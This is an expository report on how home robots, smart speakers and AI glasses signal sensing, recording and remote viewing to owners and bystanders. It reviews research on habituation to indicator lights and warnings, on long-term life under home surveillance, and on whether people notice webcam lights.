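# How embodied AI should signal ongoing observation once people stop noticing it

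## What embodied agents sense, and who needs to know

An embodied agent is an AI system with a physical body or housing and its own sensors, such as a home robot, a smart speaker or a pair of AI glasses. These devices need cameras, microphones or radar to work, and people use them in kitchens, in bedrooms and on the street. Makers usually fit a recording indicator, which is any light, sound, movement or on-screen mark that shows a sensor is in use. People tend to stop noticing the indicator over time, and often the device as well. Researchers in human-computer interaction have worked on how to keep people informed after that point since at least the early 1990s, and home robots that walk about and talk make the problem harder.

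Suppose a humanoid robot has been doing the chores in a flat for six months. In the first week, its owner watched where its head was pointing and shut the bedroom door on it. She no longer thinks about the cameras. When a friend comes to stay for the weekend, the robot opens the door. The friend might reasonably want to know whether the robot can see her, whether it is keeping what it sees, whether the images leave the flat, and whether someone is watching remotely. The owner could answer some of these questions if she thought to mention the subject. A lamp that is either on or off can indicate the answer to only one of them, and the friend has never learned which one.

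### Five sensing states

A device's sensing state is what it is currently doing with its sensors and their data. It may be off. It may be sensing without storing, using the data to steer itself or trigger a response and then discarding them. It may be storing data, which includes keeping any lasting record, such as a transcript or a note that a visitor came at nine. It may be sending data elsewhere, typically to the maker's servers. Or a person may be watching live.

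| Sensing state | Home robot | Smart speaker | AI glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Shut down | Microphones without power | Switched off in their case |
| Sensing without keeping | Crossing the room by camera | Waiting for its wake word | Reading a sign aloud to the wearer |
| Storing | Remembering earlier conversations | Voice history in the owner's account | A saved video clip |
| Sending elsewhere | Footage for training the maker's AI | A spoken request going to the cloud | A photograph going to an AI model in the cloud |
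| Watched live | A company employee steering the robot | A video call on a speaker with a screen | The wearer sharing the view on a call |

The everyday word "recording" is too coarse for most of the states in this table. It describes storing well enough, but someone may watch live without anything being recorded. The states also overlap. An employee who steers a robot from another city needs it to sense and send at the same time, whether or not it stores a copy. The states can't be ranked from harmless to bad either, because a guest coming out of the shower will mind the live viewer most, while someone in a custody dispute may care far more about an archive that never leaves the house.

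The smart speaker is the easiest case because its maker has set a definite point at which it starts sending audio. Amazon says an Echo compares sounds with the acoustic pattern of its wake word on the device itself, and streams audio to the company's cloud only after it detects a match. A visual or audible indicator marks that moment, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. The light therefore shows that the Echo is sending audio, and the microphones still work while it is dark. After a "false wake", when the software mistakes another sound for the wake word, the light comes on and the Echo sends audio although nobody made a request. The owner can press a button that disconnects power to the microphones and turns on a red light, as Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains. A visitor who knows red lights only from video cameras could easily think this one means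 the Echo is recording.

The way a company processes speech after the wake word can also change while the smart speaker stays the same. Some Echo owners used to be able to have their commands processed on the device, but according to WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, Amazon has withdrawn that option and now sends all commands to its cloud.

A robot that navigates by camera has to keep its cameras on whenever it moves. *NEO*, 1X's product page for its humanoid household robot of that name, lists a stereo pair of 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras and four microphones. It lists no laser scanner or other depth sensor, so the robot presumably relies on the cameras to find its way around the house. A "camera on" light would therefore stay lit the whole time the robot was working. The light would be accurate but nearly useless, because it would look the same whether or not a stranger was watching through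 the cameras.

A light for the microphones would do no better. In the company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) write that the robot recognises when someone is addressing it, so that it "listens and responds only when appropriate". But to tell that a remark was meant for somebody else, the software must process the remark, or at least the sound and sight of the person making it, so the robot is listening the whole time in the sense that matters to a guest.

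A useful indicator on such a machine would therefore have to show when storage begins, when data leave the home, and when a person joins. NEO does have lights, the "Emotive Ear Rings", which 1X says communicate "its state and status (battery, attention, etc.)". One pair of rings has to convey all of this, and a guest has no guide to what the signals mean. Amazon took a narrower approach with Astro, its wheeled home robot. Amazon says the light on top of Astro's periscope turns blue when the robot is recording a voice request to stream to the cloud. This gives the light one clear meaning, but leaves everything else the robot senses to some other signal.

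### Who is in range

The owner knows and controls the most because she chose the device, holds the account and has the app. The Robot Report lists two protections that 1X has promised for NEO: "no go" zones that the robot will never enter, and the ability to blur the faces of people it deals with. The owner also schedules the sessions in which a company employee guides the robot through a chore it has not learned. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, buyers in the first rollout must agree that employees wearing virtual reality headsets can see inside the home through the robot's cameras.

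Nobody else in the flat has agreed to that. A bystander is anyone within range of the sensors who neither owns nor operates the device, such as a guest, a cleaner, a child or a passer-by. A partner or flatmate who has never opened the app is in much the same position, but is exposed daily. These people know only what the device shows on its outside and what someone tells them. They can ask, object or leave, though leaving is little use as an option for a child or a live-in carer.

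A remote operator is a person elsewhere who sees through the robot's sensors or controls it. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes 1X employees at the company's California headquarters who see and hear through the robot as they steer it. The people in the room may not know that someone is watching, and the operator has little way of knowing whether they have been told.

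The operator may also be the robot's owner. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO "from anywhere in the world" with a phone and a headset, and can monitor it through the app. The person who controls all the settings may then be the one watching, and the people she lives with are the ones who most need a signal. A design that notifies only the account holder, for instance on her phone, would not alert them at all.

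People who consider buying such robots seem to anticipate some of these problems. In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans who already owned smart home devices and had used AI chatbots, and showed them a specification assembled from five social robots then on sale. The participants expected physical privacy controls and indicators of data collection, and they wanted a child's robot to ask permission each time it used the child's data. The paper also cites an earlier survey of American adults, four-fifths of them parents, who worried more about guests and children because they may be less aware of what a robot senses. The interviews are good evidence of what people want when they imagine buying a robot. But most of the participants had never encountered one, so their answers cannot show whether people would still look at the indicator, or tolerate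 the permission requests, six months after buying one.

### Feedback and control

*Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Bellotti and Sellen, 1993) is a clear early statement of the design problem. "Ubiquitous computing" meant putting computers and sensors unobtrusively into ordinary objects and rooms. Bellotti and Sellen worked with one of the first places to try it, the EuroPARC laboratory in Cambridge. A system there called RAVE put a camera, monitor, microphone and speaker in every office. A colleague could "glance" at you for a few seconds, ring you for a video call, or keep an "office-share" open more or less permanently. Anyone on the system could also keep a one-way view of the common room open on a screen indefinitely.

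They were mainly concerned with accidental intrusion. They thought spies and saboteurs already got plenty of attention, while people were intruding on one another every day without meaning to, because the technology had removed the ordinary cues. Face to face, if I can see you, you can see me. Over RAVE, one person could see another without being seen, and someone watching the common room had no perceptible presence there.

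Bellotti and Sellen proposed that designers supply feedback and control. Feedback means informing people "when and what information about them is being captured" and who is getting it. Control means letting people decide what information they give out and who can have it. Designers should ask eight questions, one about feedback and one about control for each of four matters: capture (what the system picks up), construction (what happens to the information inside, including whether the system stores it), accessibility (which people and programs can get at it) and purposes (what they want it for). The five sensing states fall mostly under the first three matters. No state covers purposes because, as Bellotti and Sellen recognized, purposes lie outside the system and people can only infer them from what happens to the data and who looks at it. They thought technical control over purposes was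 infeasible and hoped that good feedback would let people restrain misuse by social means.

In an FAQ quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says it uses data from NEO's real-world tasks to build the robot's "base intelligence". The company also says that it does not sell the data or use them to profile the customer, and that the customer can opt out, but a guest in the hallway cannot observe any of this.

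Bellotti and Sellen's 1993 framework needs one adjustment for robots. They held that capture matters most, because a person who knows what a system is picking up can adapt to whatever may follow. This is right for an office camera that people switch on and off. But when a robot needs its camera running to walk, feedback about capture never changes, and people learn more from feedback about construction (what happens to the data) and accessibility (who can get it).

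They also drew up eleven criteria for judging designs. Two of these are hard to satisfy together, because feedback should be noticeable but should not distract or annoy. In the laboratory's common room, a monitor beside the camera showed passers-by their own image. This feedback was clear and well timed but could be distracting. The less obtrusive alternative was Toby, a mannequin that drew the eye because it looked like another person in the room. The camera was at first inside Toby's head, but some visitors thought someone was deliberately hiding it, so the laboratory moved it to the mannequin's shoulder. Makers of humanoid robots put cameras in the head, where a face is at least a familiar sign of looking.

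Bellotti and Sellen also noticed that users "tend to forget" about long-running connections and what they imply. If the colleague at the other end of an office-share switched off their camera, it was easy to forget that they could still see you. Regulars at EuroPARC mostly did not worry about the common-room camera, while newcomers might. These observations come from one laboratory with a culture of trust, and they include no counts, but the flat with the robot has the same split between a resident who has stopped thinking about the camera and a visitor who has not yet had a chance to think about it.

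### What is on sale in late 2026

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. Fortune (2025) noted that the robot did none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter. Thirteen months after orders opened, few homes, if any, have one. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports full production at a factory in Hayward, California, with the first private deliveries planned by the end of the year. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming" on 3 November. The example of a flat with a NEO is therefore hypothetical, and evidence about month six has to come from older devices. Koetsier also describes 1X employees using a detached NEO head as a hub for their smart homes. A head on a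 bookshelf doesn't need to navigate, so its cameras could in principle be switched off.

Camera glasses are much further along. Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, cite market figures showing that global shipments of smart glasses without displays rose by 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025. Frames may carry cameras, microphones, motion sensors, eye trackers or radar, and the survey describes research moving towards continuous sensing and unprompted help. Wearers take these sensors outdoors, where most people in range are strangers who will never see the glasses' settings page.

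Smart speakers now sense much more than speech. Amazon says Omnisense, the sensor platform in its newer Echo devices, uses a 13-megapixel camera on the models with screens, audio, ultrasound, an accelerometer, Wi-Fi radar and measurements of the Wi-Fi signal. Alexa can use them to start a household routine when it recognises a particular person. Several of these sensors produce no picture or speech, so "recording" is a poor word for what they do.

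Apple is reportedly going further in this direction. *Apple's Flirtation With Surveillance Tech Could Put Its Reputation to the Test* (Barr, 2026) relays a claim by the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman that the company is developing small home sensors that watch at very low resolution and frame rate, use AI to interpret the scene, and record no video. The sensors are not on sale. Apple has also announced a related feature for its newest watches that will transcribe the last fifteen seconds of conversation when the user double-clicks, but the watches launched without it. Apple promises never to save raw audio, but the user can save the text, which may be what matters to the person who was talking. The watch must also hold those fifteen seconds in some form before anyone clicks, so a companion will see a sign that recording has begun only after the device has captured their words.

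The guest at the door raises three questions. The first is whether she notices the signal, and whether the owner still notices it after seeing it every day for six months. The second is what the owner and the maker owe to people in range who never consented, and for how long. The third is why she should believe a light on the robot that indicates nobody is watching.

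## How people stop noticing sensors and warnings

By the sixth month, the robot's owner no longer checks where its head is pointing. Psychologists call this decline in response habituation when it happens because a signal repeats without consequence. Habituation explains much of how people come to ignore warning lights, but it explains less about people who live among cameras, because a person can stop reacting to a camera while remaining well aware of it.

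### The main features of habituation

Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation in 1966. In August 2007, researchers who studied habituation in a wide range of species met to review the list, and Rankin and colleagues published the result in *Habituation revisited* (2009). They kept most of the list and added a characteristic relating to long-term habituation.

Suppose a robot turns on a small light each time it starts to store video. The first time, the owner looks up. When nothing follows, she is a little less likely to look up the next time. With repetition, her response falls quickly, then more slowly, until it levels off at what *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, an article on experiments with rewards, calls an "asymptotic level". People habituate faster to a faint light than to a bright one, and faster to a frequent light than to a rare one. This is a problem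 for designers who follow Bellotti and Sellen's advice that feedback should not annoy, because the least annoying lights are faint.

Repetition still has an effect after the response has disappeared. An owner who no longer looks up at the light is still learning to ignore it, and the more it repeats, the longer her response will take to come back.

An owner's response to the light can recover, at least in part, if the light stays off for a while. An owner who returns from two weeks' holiday might well look up the first few times it comes on. But when the response repeatedly declines and recovers, each decline tends to be faster than the one before.

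In dishabituation, a different and striking event restores the response without any rest. If the robot drops a glass, for example, the owner looks up at the next flash of the familiar light. This is part of the evidence that habituation is a kind of learning rather than sensory fatigue, since a breaking glass would not relieve tired eyes. The effect wears off with repetition, for instance if the robot drops a glass every day.

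Habituation to one signal also spreads to similar ones, which psychologists call generalisation. Homes are full of small lights on routers, chargers and televisions that people have learned to ignore, so a new light on a robot may get little attention from the start. The problem is worse if one light shows both battery level and sensing state, as NEO's ear rings may, because the owner will see many battery signals for each one about privacy.

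In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain habituation as the result of an unconscious comparison. When someone first sees a signal, her brain forms a mental model of it. The brain then compares each later signal with the model and suppresses its response if the two match. If they don't, it treats the signal as new and she pays attention again. The model fades when she hasn't seen the signal for a while, which explains why her response recovers. If they are right, people should habituate more slowly to a warning whose appearance keeps changing, because it keeps failing to match the model.

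*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it takes place. If that holds for indicator lights, an owner who has stopped noticing a robot's light in the kitchen might notice it again in the bedroom, whereas a smart speaker that stays on one shelf is always in the same setting.

### A curve with illustrative numbers

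The decline usually follows something close to a negative exponential. A simple version is

r(n) = r_min + (r_0 − r_min)e^(−kn)

Here r(n) is the strength of the response after n earlier exposures, r_0 is its initial strength, r_min is the floor, and k sets how fast the response declines. Let the response be the chance that the owner glances at the light when it comes on. As an illustration, suppose r_0 is 0.90, r_min is 0.10 and k is 0.05. After ten exposures, e^(−0.5) is 0.61, so the chance of a glance is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.61, or 0.59.

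| Earlier exposures (n) | e^(−0.05n) | Chance of a glance (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The part of the response above the floor halves about every 14 exposures (ln 2 divided by k). If the light comes on ten times a day, the owner's response is close to the floor within ten days, and by the sixth month she has seen the light about 1,800 times. If it came on once a week, her response would take nearly two years to fall that far, and in practice longer, because it would have time to recover between exposures.

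The formula has no term for time, so recovery has to be added separately. Suppose that two weeks away restores 30% of the drop in the owner's chance of glancing. That chance rises from 0.11 to 0.11 + 0.30 × 0.79, or 0.35. Ten more exposures, or one day at home, reduce it to 0.25. If k has risen to 0.08 because she has been through the cycle before, the same day reduces it to 0.21.

A researcher can't tell from a single measurement why someone ignores a light. The owner glances at it 11% of the time after 100 exposures. A guest might also glance 11% of the time on her first evening, because she takes the light for a battery indicator. Her r_0 is low, but she hasn't habituated. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would have to follow each person over time or test whether the response recovers after a period without the light.

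The curve is also based on separate exposures, so it is of little use for understanding a light that never goes off, such as the "camera on" light of a robot that navigates by camera.

### Experiments with security warnings

The most directly relevant measurements come from research on pop-up warnings on computers and phones. Like recording lights, these warnings appear often, and usually nothing bad follows. Unlike a light, which requires no response, a pop-up typically blocks the screen until the user answers it.

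Vance and colleagues summarise several earlier laboratory and online experiments. In one, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. In a follow-up the next year, the same group found that showing the box more often cut the proportion who recognised a change to about a third. Similarly, an owner who has learned to ignore a recording indicator, such as a ring of light, may keep ignoring it when it changes colour to signal something else.

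In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance, and compared it with conventional warnings in two experiments. One measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), and the other recorded mouse cursor movements. In both, people habituated substantially less to the changing warning. Like the other experiments of the time, however, these did not follow people from day to day, so they could not show whether attention recovered overnight or whether the advantage of the changing warning lasted.

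Vance and colleagues studied both questions by scanning 15 people aged 19 to 29 for about half an hour on five consecutive days, while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated the severity of the warnings among them. Forty warnings each appeared four times a day. Twenty of these always looked the same, and the other twenty appeared in four versions: with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The rest of the images were ordinary software screens. Some of these were new every day, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

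Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated within a session, and activity in the insula, a deeper region, fell from day to day. Participants also looked around the images less, making about a fifth fewer fixations, or brief pauses of the eye on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per image on day one to 7.35 on day five. They regained an average of 0.37 fixations overnight. Each repetition within a day reduced the count by about a quarter of a fixation, so a night's rest reversed the effect of only one or two repetitions. By day five, the scans showed no significant recovery.

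Participants habituated less to the warnings that varied, both within a day and across the week, even though the same four versions repeated every day and none was new after the first day. The researchers had also predicted a stronger overnight recovery for the varied warnings but did not find one.

The same researchers also ran a field experiment, in conditions closer to ordinary life than a scanner. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps every weekday on their own Android phones. The apps came from a store the researchers built but presented as someone else's. Before each installation, the store displayed a warning that listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, sell their browsing data or record from the microphone at any time, and the students had to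 pass a quiz on these rules before starting. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. For 55 students the warning always looked the same, and for the other 47 it changed among 16 designs, half of them animated.

Students who saw a fixed warning and students who saw a changing one both began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the fixed-warning group refused 55% and the changing-warning group refused 76%.

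In the researchers' statistical model, each further showing of the fixed warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%, too little for anyone to notice from one day to the next. Over the 71 or so warnings that a typical student saw, the odds would fall by more than four-fifths. The changing warning lowered the odds by about 1.2% each time. The odds also recovered after a break, roughly doubling for the first risky warning after a day or more without any, although this estimate is much less certain.

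Students who installed a risky app never came to any harm, so some may have realized that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation but reply that it applied equally to the students with the changing warning, who stayed more careful. This is a good reply about the gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain why the students with the changing warning still lost 11 points, which could be due to habituation, disbelief or boredom with the task. The cause matters for robots because an owner who ignores a recording light after months without harm has concluded, perhaps reasonably, that the recording is harmless, and varying the light's appearance will not necessarily change her mind.

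The students also had more reason to pay attention than most robot owners. Their instructions warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Even so, by the end, those who saw the fixed warning installed nearly half of the apps they had promised to avoid. People would presumably stop noticing an indicator sooner if it required no decision and ignoring it carried no penalty, though the experiment did not test such an indicator.

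Habituation also generalises in these settings. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one using fMRI, in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. Because the process is unconscious, this may happen even to people who can tell the two apart when they think about it. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked or worked differently from notifications. This is a reason to make a robot's signal that a remote operator is watching clearly different from its battery light.

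### Four reasons for not reacting

A student who installs a forbidden app has plainly failed to heed a warning, but it is harder to know why someone walks past a camera without reacting. They may not have noticed the camera, may not know what it is, or may have noticed it once and become habituated to it. They may be resigned, meaning they know they are being observed and have given up trying to prevent it. Or they may accept it, meaning they know about it, could prevent it and do not mind.

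A better indicator light could help someone who has not noticed the camera or has habituated to it. It would not help someone who is resigned to the camera, because she already knows it is there and has no way to refuse it. Researchers who study people living with sensors tend to describe all three cases as getting used to the sensors, so their findings need to be sorted by case.

### Months under observation

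For the year-long Helsinki Privacy Experiment, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues put video cameras with microphones into ten households and logged the use of computers, phones, the wireless network, televisions, DVDs and customer cards. Their 2012 paper, *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, covers the first six months. According to Aalto University's announcement, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance*, the twelve participants filled in questionnaires every month and gave interviews at six and twelve months.

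The surveillance caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger in all but one of them. One household left at six months because it found the loss of privacy and anonymity unbearable. On a standardised scale, however, the effects on mental health were far smaller than those of depression or alcoholism.

The participants' reactions levelled off after about three months. The researchers attributed this to changes in behaviour, although it looks like habituation. Almost everyone had changed their behaviour to control what the system picked up, either by hiding activities from the sensors at home or by moving them elsewhere. A person who takes care to dress out of the camera's view still notices the camera, and her anxiety may level off because she keeps it in mind and has found a way to avoid it.

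Oulasvirta said that these arrangements made the home "fragile", because any unexpected social event could upset them. An unannounced guest, for example, wouldn't know the household's private rules about which corner is safe.

The participants found computer logging as disturbing as the cameras, which surprised the researchers. Habituation theory has a hard time explaining this, because a logging program has no lens or flashing light and so gave the participants little to habituate to. They were bothered by what they knew about it. Oulasvirta and colleagues conclude that people can gradually grow accustomed to surveillance "even if they oppose it". Their opposition rules out acceptance for most of these households, and the hiding makes plain habituation unlikely. Resignation fits better, although people who were still hiding things had not entirely given up. The participants had answered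 an internet advertisement for the experiment, so they probably minded cameras less than average, and the distress in an ordinary household could be greater.

*The paradox of privacy protection* (Roques, Vidal and colleagues, 2025) describes something much closer to forgetting. Between 2018 and 2022, four pairs of students took turns living for an academic year in a French flat with more than 70 sensors for movement, energy use and interaction with objects. They paid no rent or bills. The researchers held 48 monthly interviews with them, both individually and in pairs, and the students could also keep a logbook.

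At first the students tried to protect themselves. Béa stopped heating parts of the flat even though she was cold, apparently because she worried what the researchers would think of her. Others looked for reassurance in the rules on who could see their data. Flo, who spent a Covid lockdown alone in the flat, complained in December 2020 that he was constantly aware of the sensors, and left to spend a week with his family. By February he was tired of behaving perfectly and had stopped trying.

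After this fatigue, some students decided that the data were not sensitive after all. Others concluded, as Dany put it in March 2020, that "our data are collected whatever we do". Eventually several said that being watched was normal, or that they forgot about it. Haya said in May 2022 that the cameras were "just part of the decor now".

Roques and colleagues call Dany's attitude acceptance, a word they use for both fatalism and a considered decision to stop worrying. Under this report's definitions, his fatalism is resignation. In their account, this attitude comes before habituation. The students first give up protecting themselves on purpose, and later no longer think of it. This suggests that one person can pass through several conditions in a year. For example, a robot's owner may be resigned to its cameras at Christmas and have forgotten them by the summer.

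The evidence for the last step is weaker. Roques and colleagues cite the standard definition of habituation, a declining response to a repeated stimulus, but their evidence comes mostly from interviews with students, who had to think about the cameras to report forgetting them. Answering questions about the sensors every month also reminded the students of them, so they may have forgotten less than people in an ordinary home would. But they may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since being judged by the researchers was one of their main worries throughout.

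The participants were also likely to react more calmly than most people. The researchers screened out applicants who scored high on neuroticism, to avoid bias from emotional instability, and the eight who moved in had free housing to lose. Even so, worries about the sensors, the use of the data and other people's judgement came up throughout each year. The students seem to have stopped acting on these worries while they still had them.

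### Cameras and speakers after several years

People who work in someone else's home are in a different position from students who chose a rent-free flat. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compared 30 interviews about smart homes in Jordan from 2022 with 28 from 2025, 16 of them with people who had taken part before. The interviewees were householders, domestic workers, policymakers, labour lawyers and activists. Most of Jordan's domestic workers are migrants, and the country's sponsorship system bars them from resigning or changing jobs without their employer's written approval.

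In 2022 the workers voiced discomfort and occasionally questioned the cameras. In 2025 they objected less but described being more aware of the cameras than ever, so a researcher who counted only complaints could have mistaken the change for habituation or acceptance. One worker who cares for patients said she could not relax, and a maid said she would "start acting for the camera", conscious even of how long she paused. Another worker said, "I cannot say anything." An activist told the researchers that workers who seem to accept the cameras are often doing so to survive.

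This is a clear case of resignation. Attention to the cameras had not declined, and the number of devices had grown. One maid remembered perhaps one camera in the past, but now found devices everywhere and didn't know which were recording. Meanwhile, the householders, who controlled the devices, had come to treat monitoring as a normal part of running a home.

The comparison is limited because only seven domestic workers took part in 2025, four of them for the second time, and two rounds of interviews three years apart can't show how any one person changed in between. Participants also had to know about smart devices and privacy issues already, so the study could hardly have found a worker who had never noticed, for example, a camera in the nursery.

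Owners of smart speakers have more control over the device, and some still use that control after years of ownership. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 16 people in Riyadh and Jeddah who had owned a speaker for between eight months and eight years. Many muted the microphone or cut the power before a sensitive conversation. One woman did not trust the mute button, so she unplugged the speaker instead. Others were careful about what they said near the speaker or kept it out of the rooms where guests sat.

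These owners still noticed their speakers, at least when something private came up. One reason may be that false activations kept reminding them. Several participants described the device activating when nobody had called it, and one had stopped talking until she could turn it off. A false activation works rather like the dropped glass, because an unexpected event makes people notice something they had been ignoring. If so, an unreliable speaker keeps its owner more alert than a reliable one, though making speakers unreliable would be a poor design choice.

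The study can't show how attention changed over the years, because Alorini and colleagues questioned each owner during only one period. They also prompted the owners for a week beforehand, with privacy diaries and imagined scenes in which a speaker recorded a private conversation or a third party gained access to it. That would have reminded most owners that the speaker has a microphone. Owners could also have been muting their speakers out of habit, without much thought.

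The owners' accounts of their feelings were not always reliable either. A man who had used speakers for eight years first said that he did not mind, but later brought up fears about passwords and leaks. A researcher using a short questionnaire would have recorded him as accepting.

The same interviews include a good example of people never noticing a device. A 19-year-old kept his speaker in his bedroom for privacy and said that his family did not know about it. He turned it off when someone came in. If he forgot, a visitor who didn't know about the speaker would have no reason to react to it and could not become habituated to it. Alorini and colleagues note that earlier research by Lau had identified placement and bystanders' privacy as critical issues for speakers.

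### Observations that would tell the conditions apart

Asking people whether they have got used to a device is not enough. Researchers could first ask them, before anyone mentions sensors, which things in the room can see or hear. They could then remove the signal for a few weeks, or change it, and watch whether people look when it returns. Finally, they could offer an off switch that people can use without any disadvantage and that no employer or partner can monitor.

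| Condition | Asked without warning what can record | When the signal returns or changes | Given a free and private off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never noticed | Leaves the device out | Shows no earlier response to recover | Decides for the first time |
| Habituated | Leaves it out, or remembers it late | Looks again for a while | May use it, once reminded |
| Resigned | Names it readily | Learns little that she did not know | Uses it |
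| Accepting | Names it readily | Learns little that she did not know | Leaves the device on |

An off switch helps distinguish resignation from acceptance, because the two look the same until people can easily refuse observation. The students in the French flat could stop data transmission only in an emergency. If they had been free to stop it on an ordinary evening, a monthly count of how often they did so would have been better evidence of acceptance or resignation than their saying that they no longer cared.

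The order of the tests also matters, because asking a person about cameras reminds her of them. Even if she had forgotten them a minute earlier, she will answer knowing they are there, and may then discover whether she minds them. Similarly, the robot's owner might sincerely describe its cameras when a guest asks, despite having walked past them undressed that morning without thinking about them.

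None of these studies put a robot in the home, and habituation theory suggests that people could stop noticing a robot's signals either faster or more slowly than the signals studied. A robot moves from room to room and turns its head, so its owner encounters its signals in different places and from different angles, which should slow habituation. But she also sees it move all day for reasons unrelated to recording. If she learns to ignore its turning head while it empties the dishwasher, she is likely to ignore the same movement when a remote operator is looking around her bedroom.

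## Whether people see and understand recording lights

An owner can stop noticing a light only if she once noticed it. A friend staying for the weekend has never seen the robot's light before, and it works as a signal for her only if all four of these conditions are met. The light must be on whenever the sensor is in the state that the light indicates. It must be in view, meaning that it faces her and is bright enough to see. She must pay attention to it, and she must understand what it means.

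Each link depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply:

P(informed) = P(lit) × P(in view | lit) × P(attended to | in view) × P(understood | attended to)

The vertical bar means "given that". If each link holds 80% of the time, the light informs people only 41% of the time. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a brighter light does little for people who don't know what it means.

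### Webcam lights in the laboratory

In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) measured the last two links under conditions that ensured the first two. They recruited 98 people through Craigslist for a study they described as being about how people perform tasks on a laptop. Each participant sat facing a laptop with a blue light beside the webcam lens and spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the light came on and the webcam recorded for ten seconds. Participants then took a short paper test on the desk in front of the laptop, and the webcam recorded them for another ten seconds.

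Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened. Of the 98 participants, 27 mentioned the light or the webcam for the computer task, and none did for the paper task. The researchers then showed them a list of possible events that included a light turning on above the screen. For the computer task, 45% said the light had turned on, compared with 5% for the paper task.

Asking whether anything unexpected happened can miss people who saw the light but think webcam lights come on all the time, and a checkbox can count people who saw nothing and guessed. The webcam recordings support the higher figures. Among the 94 people who let the researchers use their recordings, 49% looked into the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper task. Some of these glances may have been chance, since the camera could not record how often people looked at it while it was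 off.

Many of those who noticed the light did not report what it meant. Of the 44 people who ticked the light for the computer task, 20 did not also tick that the webcam had begun recording. Portnoff and colleagues point out that some may have missed the instruction that they could choose more than one answer, so the true share who did not understand the light could be lower. Their online survey of 492 American webcam owners suggests that even people who know what the light means can explain it away. Nineteen of them had seen their webcam light come on when they were not using the camera, and 18 of the 19 put it down to normal behaviour or human error.

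The laboratory figures allow a rough estimate of how often a recording light would inform a robot's guest. About 45% of people attended to the light during the computer task, and about 55% of those also reported a recording. If, for illustration, the robot's light comes on in 90% of the cases when the robot stores video, and faces the guest in half of those, the chance that it informs her is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.55, or about 11%. If she always noticed a light in front of her, the chance would still be only about 25%.

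### A larger mark on the screen

In a second experiment with 81 new participants, Portnoff and colleagues tried a more obtrusive signal. When the webcam turned on, a translucent red camera icon filled the screen and blinked three times, then shrank into the corner and kept blinking until the ten seconds were up. Of the participants, 44 were randomly assigned to get this icon as well as the blue light, and the other 37 got only the light. Everyone watched the talk and then did the test on paper. When prompted, 93% of those who got the icon said they had noticed it during the talk, and 59% said they had during the paper test.

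If someone divides her time equally between the two kinds of task, and her webcam is equally likely to turn on during either, her chance of noticing the signal is the average of the two figures.

| Answers when prompted | Computer task | Paper task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the blue light (first experiment) | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Noticed the on-screen mark | 93% | 59% | 76% |
| Reported a recording, blue light only (second experiment) | 38% | 5% | 22% |
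| Reported a recording, with the on-screen mark | 25% | 18% | 22% |

The mark raised the chance of noticing the signal from 25% to 76%. Yet the share of people who reported that the webcam had recorded them was 22% on average both with and without the mark. Several participants who had noticed the mark remembered only red arrows, shapes or symbols. Others may have understood it but thought that ticking "a red camera image appeared" was enough, so the last row probably understates how many people understood. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that the mark made more people aware that a camera was filming them.

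The mark differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these made the difference. Blinking alone may not be enough. In a pilot, Portnoff and colleagues made the ordinary light blink once every two seconds, the fastest their hardware allowed, and it did not do significantly better than a steady light.

These percentages measure whether people notice the signal when it is new, and nobody knows what the 93% would be after six months of video calls. Each participant saw the signal twice in a session of an hour or less, and the red camera was entirely new to most of them. The students in Vance and colleagues' field experiment also started out careful, but became much less so within three weeks.

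Of the 24 participants who said a webcam had turned on unexpectedly in the past, 21% noticed the signal during the computer task, compared with 57% of the 143 who had never had this happen. Portnoff and colleagues suggest that people who have had this experience rely on other protection, since more of them covered their lens at home. But the result is hard to interpret because it pools both experiments, and the two groups may have had different proportions of people who were shown the large red mark rather than only the small blue light.

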